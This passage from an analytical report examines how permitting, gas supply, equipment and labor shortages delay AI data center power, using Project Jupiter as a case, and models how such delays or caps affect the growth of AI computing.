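Federal rules require a long review for most gas plants that could emit more than 250 tons a year of any one pollutant. A plant with good controls might emit 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 250 MW running all year emits about 241 tons, so a gigawatt campus will usually exceed that threshold. In November 2025, Jupiter's developers applied for two separate plants, one of them with 54 small turbines. The other could have emitted 521 tons a year, and the developers offered to limit it to 248.9. State officials replied that they could not enforce a limit so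 close to the threshold. The developers lowered both limits to 245 tons, but the state received 7,155 public comments and decided to hold a hearing.

In April 2026 Project Jupiter's developers dropped the turbines and applied again with 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells, which would cut nitrogen oxides by about 92 percent, to 37 tons a year. Fuel cells that run on natural gas still release carbon dioxide. D'Ammassa (2026), in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*, put projected greenhouse gas emissions at 10.1 million tons a year.

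New Mexico's supreme court halted the permit process for Project Jupiter in August and let it resume on September 17 (Salas (2026), *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). State staff then noticed that some of the pollution estimates had doubled in newer modeling (Searchlight New Mexico (2026), *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions*). The hearing was first planned for October 19 but had not taken place by November 5. By then the developers had, for the first time, joined the state in asking for a further delay, and the finished buildings on the campus had no power (Gentin (2026), *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality permit*).

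The site has no gas either, so a permit would not have been enough to start the plant, and more turbines would not have opened Jupiter any sooner. The pipeline company Transwestern had a contract to begin supply on August 15, 2026. Federal regulators had not approved a route by then, and the company moved the date to February 1, 2027. Holbrook and colleagues checked 33 similar pipelines and found none that regulators had approved as fast as the new date requires. They expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full supply for the 2.45 GW plant in mid-2028.

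Some states approve on-site power plants faster than others. xAI put the power plant for its second Memphis data center just across the state line in Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to a year as temporary units, then approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant. Texas authorized a 560 MW fuel cell plant in 26 days for a $900 fee, though such a permit doesn't require the developer to have a customer, funding or a gas supply. Developers can also build pipelines within Texas with only the state regulator's approval, which helps explain why so many on-site plants are going there.

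### What an on-site plant still needs

Workers are also scarce. SemiAnalysis estimates that American data center construction will be short 288,000 workers in 2027. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers, and the country has about 10,200. Engines don't need boilermakers but do need electricians, whom data center builders are also trying to hire, while fuel cells avoid the scarcest trades.

An isolated plant has to absorb swings in demand that the grid would otherwise absorb. Power demand at xAI's first Memphis site jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft, so xAI added 150 MW of batteries to smooth it. Fuel cells respond slowly, so Bloom pairs them with supercapacitors, which store small amounts of energy and release it almost instantly. SemiAnalysis estimates that Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest installation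 so far is 58 MW.

All the on-site options also need transformers and switchgear. The Shackelford County campus will have more than 500 engines, and each must connect to the site's medium-voltage network through a breaker. Holbrook and colleagues think this equipment is becoming a bigger constraint than the generators, partly because the data halls compete for the same standard units. Equipment shortages also delay grid connections. Utilities have told developers to expect power in 2027 and later moved the date to 2029 because the transformers and high-voltage breakers would not arrive sooner.

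## What power delays do to the growth of AI computing

If equipment shortages determine how fast AI computing grows, data centers should be opening late, usually because they lack power. Analysts disagree about how many are late, partly because they start from different lists of projects.

### How many data centers are late

The most widely repeated estimate of these delays comes from the research firm Sightline Climate. Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, counted 777 projects of more than 50 MW announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due to open during 2026. By February, builders had started on only about 5 GW. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although a large site usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. Wang thought 30 to 50 percent of the 16 GW could be late.

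That range is a judgment rather than a count of late projects. Wang based the lower figure on 2025, when 26 percent of the expected capacity was delayed. By Sightline's own building times, all 11 GW would miss the year, which is 69 percent of the total. Even if only half of the 16 GW opened on time, the world would gain 8 GW, a third more than the nearly 6 GW that Sightline counted for 2025. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, Wang expected 2026 to beat the 2025 record.

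The estimate changed as other outlets repeated it. On April 1 Bloomberg published an article on American dependence on Chinese electrical parts, using Sightline's figures for the United States. According to Futurism's account of the article, developers planned to open 12 GW there in 2026, and only a third of it was under construction. TechSpot then applied the 30 to 50 percent estimate to American sites alone, described them as "delayed or canceled", and blamed electrical equipment and power. Sightline's estimate was global, and Sightline also blamed local opposition. Its database listed nine cancellations at the time, though Wang said in *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead.

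SemiAnalysis responded in June with *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). It reported that the firm's forecasts for North America at the end of 2026 had barely changed in six months, by about 1 percent for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves and less than 5 percent for sites built to lease. It argued that Sightline had counted announcements that no careful forecaster would have dated to 2026. For example, the developer of Data City, a 5 GW project, had promised 300 MW that year, but satellite images showed no work on the site.

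The two firms could both be right, because they measure different things. Sightline assesses whether projects will meet their developers' dates, while SemiAnalysis estimates its own dates from permits, filings and satellite images, and usually puts early-stage projects in 2028 or later. If a developer promised a site for 2026 and it opened in 2028, it would be two years late by Sightline's measure but on time by SemiAnalysis's, provided SemiAnalysis had forecast 2028.

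Small revisions show that a forecast is stable, but it can still be inaccurate. Knuhtsen and colleagues count as a success their forecast that CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. But the forecast matched CoreWeave's own target, and half the year was still to come.

They also object that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Both figures may be correct, because Sightline's 5 GW covers only sites due in 2026. JLL's *Data center sector enters hyperdrive as Texas prepares to dethrone Virginia* (2025) puts North America's construction pipeline at 35 GW, regardless of opening date.

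A third count supports parts of both positions. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) uses records of individual sites from the data firm Aterio. In the past, 72 percent of data centers due within four quarters opened on time. Goldman expected about 60 percent to do so in the coming year, close to Sightline's view, but still expected total openings to rise. The United States added 6.4 GW in 2024, 8.5 GW in 2025 and 2.2 GW in the first quarter of 2026, and Goldman forecast another 11.5 GW by December. That would bring the 2026 total to 13.7 GW, 61 percent more than in 2025, but additions would have to average 3.8 GW a quarter for the rest of the year.

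Later reports suggest that openings did speed up. In the first half of 2026, Dallas added more than 2 GW and the Austin and San Antonio area added 1.7 GW (Steele, 2026, *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record*). In six months, those two markets added the equivalent of more than 40 percent of what Goldman counted for the whole country in 2025, although JLL and Goldman may define capacity differently.

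The largest AI sites grew too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had 0.3 GW in operation in April. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the campus at 0.824 GW of IT power in November, behind 0.946 GW at Colossus 2, the second Memphis site, and 1.037 GW at Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic. Epoch expects about 80 percent of such estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

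### Why projects slip

Goldman's analysts name supply chain and labor shortages as the most common causes of delay. But the supply chain includes far more than turbines and transformers, and a project's delay tends to have several causes.

DataOne, the builder of a New Jersey campus for the AI cloud company Nebius, planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. Late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, and fitting out the building took longer still. About 25 MW was running in mid-December 2025, compared with the 100 MW promised for the end of the year. DataOne probably finished the first 50 MW in January or February, after 10 or 11 months, which is still very fast for the industry.

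The developer Core Scientific blamed delays at Denton, Texas, on permits, weather, construction problems and a redesign connected with Nvidia's GB200 chips. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploded transformer also contributed.

Dates for a single site can be very uncertain, even for people who watch it closely. In June 2026, Oracle told investors that it would deliver Project Jupiter in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expected no power there before 2029 because the site lacked a gas pipeline. By September, it expected the first gas to arrive in spring 2027.

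OpenAI and Oracle dropped one prominent proposed expansion for reasons other than power. Sightline Climate reported that they had discussed enlarging Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2 GW but gave up over financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its own needs. Epoch AI now lists an expansion by Crusoe at Abilene with Microsoft as the user.

SemiAnalysis partly agrees with Bloomberg about Chinese equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that more American developers are buying Chinese electrical equipment, often through brokers, and that xAI probably uses transformers and breakers from the Chinese maker Sieyuan. They see this as relief from the shortage, whereas Bloomberg presented it as a weakness. Experienced developers also order transformers and switchgear well before the building goes up, which fits Wang's statement to Latitude Media that delays are worst among smaller and newer developers.

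### A delay and a cap

How much a shortage slows AI computing depends on whether it acts as a delay or a cap. With a delay, every site opens some months late. With a cap, only a certain number of gigawatts can come online each year, no matter how much developers want to build.

If AI computing capacity doubles every ten months and every site opens six months late, capacity on any given date is 2^(−6/10), or 66 percent, of what it would have been. Capacity still doubles every ten months, but it reaches each level six months later.

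A cap on how much power can be added each year slows growth more over time. Suppose the world starts with 30 GW of power for AI data centers and can add only 20 GW a year. The total grows 67 percent in the first year, 40 percent in the second and 29 percent in the third, because the same 20 GW is a smaller share of a larger total.

Better chips offset part of the effect of power delays. Leading AI chips do about 40 percent more computing per watt each year, according to Epoch AI. The table applies that gain only to newly added power capacity and assumes the old chips stay in place.

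| Time | Power | Growth in power | Computing (start = 100) | Growth in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 GW | | 100 | |
| After 1 year | 50 GW | 67% | 193 | 93% |
| After 2 years | 70 GW | 40% | 324 | 68% |
| After 3 years | 90 GW | 29% | 507 | 56% |

Under such a cap, growth in computing keeps falling toward 40 percent a year, the rate at which chips improve in computing per watt. Owners could get more computing from the same power by replacing old chips, since a three-year-old chip does only about 36 percent as much per watt as a new one.

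A delay that keeps getting longer also lowers the growth rate. If sites fall three months further behind schedule each year, nine months of planned growth takes a year, and a doubling time of 10 months becomes about 13 months.

Equipment backlogs can delay the growth of AI computing or limit its rate. A buyer who foresees a long lead time can order earlier. But factories can make only so much equipment a year, and a buyer can get around that limit only by taking equipment from another buyer or using a different kind. GE Vernova plans to raise its turbine output from 20 GW a year to 30 GW by 2030, or about 11 percent a year, so growth in AI computing would slow sharply if it depended on those turbines alone.

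### What the growth figures show

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that the computing used to train the largest models could keep growing fourfold each year through 2030. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would need more than 5 GW of power.

In 2025 Epoch made a new forecast with EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute. The computing used for training had grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) assumes that hardware efficiency will improve by 33 to 52 percent a year and that training runs will get 10 to 20 percent longer each year, which spreads the work over more time. Dividing 4.2 by those two factors leaves power growing 2.3 to 2.9 times a year. Using these rates and the historical power growth rate of 2.2 times a year, the forecast was that the largest training runs would need 4 to 16 GW in 2030, up from 100 to 150 MW in 2025.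 This is the power AI companies would want if the trends continued. Epoch did not model the limits on supply in detail and was not certain that the upper end was feasible.

So far the largest sites have kept up their growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and its computing capacity has doubled every seven. The two rates are consistent once better chips are included. Doubling every ten months means power grows 2.3 times a year, and multiplying by 1.4 for better chips gives 3.2 times, which is a doubling about every seven months.

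On current plans, growth in the largest site's power looks slower over the next two years. The biggest site in Epoch's November ranking where construction has begun is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. Growing from 1,037 MW to that level in about 18 months would mean a doubling time of 16 months. At the old pace, the largest site would have about 3.6 GW by then. But developers have taken sites from empty land to operation in under two years, so a larger site not yet on the list could still open in 2028. Even at the slower pace, the largest site would pass 4 GW in 2029, but it would not reach 16 GW until about 2032.

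Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, doubling roughly every nine months. Dividing by 1.4, the yearly growth in computing per watt, suggests that the power needed to run newly sold chips has grown by nearly 80 percent a year. It would not have grown if there had been a fixed cap on new gigawatts.

Sales grew faster in 2023, at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI links this to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Nvidia's new H100 chip, and finds no statistically significant slowdown since 2024. A power limit could take time to affect chip sales, though, because buyers order chips before their sites are ready.

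### How much capacity is coming

Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that the United States will add 21 GW of data centers in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. They therefore don't expect a fixed cap on annual additions, which would grow about 41 percent a year. Combined with the 40 percent yearly gain in computing per watt, this would let the computing added each year double annually. That is a little slower than the recent 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales, even though the forecast is one of the highest. The comparison is loose because the forecast covers all American data centers and the chip sales are worldwide.

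Goldman's figure for 2026 is about a third lower than SemiAnalysis's, but it forecasts 36 GW opening in 2027. If SemiAnalysis's additions grow evenly, the two forecasts reach almost the same total for 2026 and 2027, about 50 GW, and differ mostly in timing.

Other forecasts are much lower. Data Center Frontier's *Reports* cites a Synergy Research forecast that American capacity will double within three years, or grow about 26 percent a year. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) estimates that the world will add somewhat over 100 GW in five years, or about 20 GW a year, the same as the cap in the table. With the same even growth, the United States alone would add about 236 GW from 2026 to 2030 under SemiAnalysis's forecast.

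The investment bank Jefferies also sees physical supply falling behind. It counted 8.9 GW of data centre capacity opened in 2025 against demand for 21.1 GW, according to ANI's *AI-driven data centre demand far outstrips supply despite record hyperscaler spending* (2026). Demand here means what customers would have taken, so the gap of about 12 GW does not measure project delays.

### Whether chips wait for power

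In June 2026, Jefferies expected chip makers to ship more chips than data centers could house. The AI chips forecast for 2026 would need around 30 GW, almost 19 GW of it in North America. These figures probably cover only that year's new chips, since Epoch had already counted about 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025. Whether the North American chips could all run depends on how much data center capacity opens, which is disputed. Goldman's figure of 13.7 GW of American openings would leave several gigawatts of chips without a place to run, while SemiAnalysis's 21 GW would let nearly all of them run, though other computing needs some of the space.

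Chips are also scarce, and in November Epoch AI still described demand for them as greater than supply. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google in the third quarter, 65 percent more than in the second, so buyers were not refusing chips for lack of power. A company that designs its own chips may be short of sites while an AI lab that rents computing is short of chips.

The unpowered chips that CSIS described in 2025 point to a shortage of power, but a shortage can exist without many chips in storage. A chip that waits six months falls about 15 percent behind the newest ones in computing per watt, so a careful buyer times delivery to match the site's opening. Low vacancy is also weak evidence, because the 1 percent vacancy rate that JLL reports for North American data center space does not count leased halls that are not yet filled with chips as vacant.

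Even where chips go unused because a site isn't ready, the cause may not be a lack of power. Jefferies lists shortages of engineers, construction workers and cooling equipment, as well as transformers and backup generators. In August, Epoch AI's Campbell Hutcheson concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That could change, since Epoch also expected that by the third quarter of 2026 the five largest cloud companies would be investing more than their operations brought in.

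### One giant site or many smaller ones

A power shortage can hold back the largest training runs without much reducing the world's total AI computing. In late 2025, the 13 large American sites that Epoch AI tracked held about 15 percent of that total, or an average of little more than 1 percent each. If one had opened a year late, the total would hardly have changed, but the lab that planned to train its next model there would have been without its main site for that year.

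A giant site needs all its power in one place, so it will probably need a new power plant or transmission line. Smaller sites can use spare capacity in many parts of the grid, and much AI work can run at them. Inference (running finished models for users) can run almost anywhere, and Epoch estimated in 2025 that it took about a third of AI's power, with training and experiments taking about a third each.

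Developers can also split a training run across several sites if the sites exchange model updates over fast connections. EPRI reports that developers have done this between data centers 15 to 50 miles apart, and Google DeepMind has trained models across more than one campus. Epoch AI has worked out how a 10 GW training run could use a dozen sites across thousands of kilometers. Each would need about 830 MW, roughly the size of the Abilene data center in November 2026. Epoch still expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

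A lab can also train for longer. A run planned for 100 days could finish in about 200 on half the power, by running half as many of the same chips at a time. But many runs already last more than 100 days, and EPRI expects competition to discourage much longer ones, because a model that takes too long to train may be out of date by the time it is finished.
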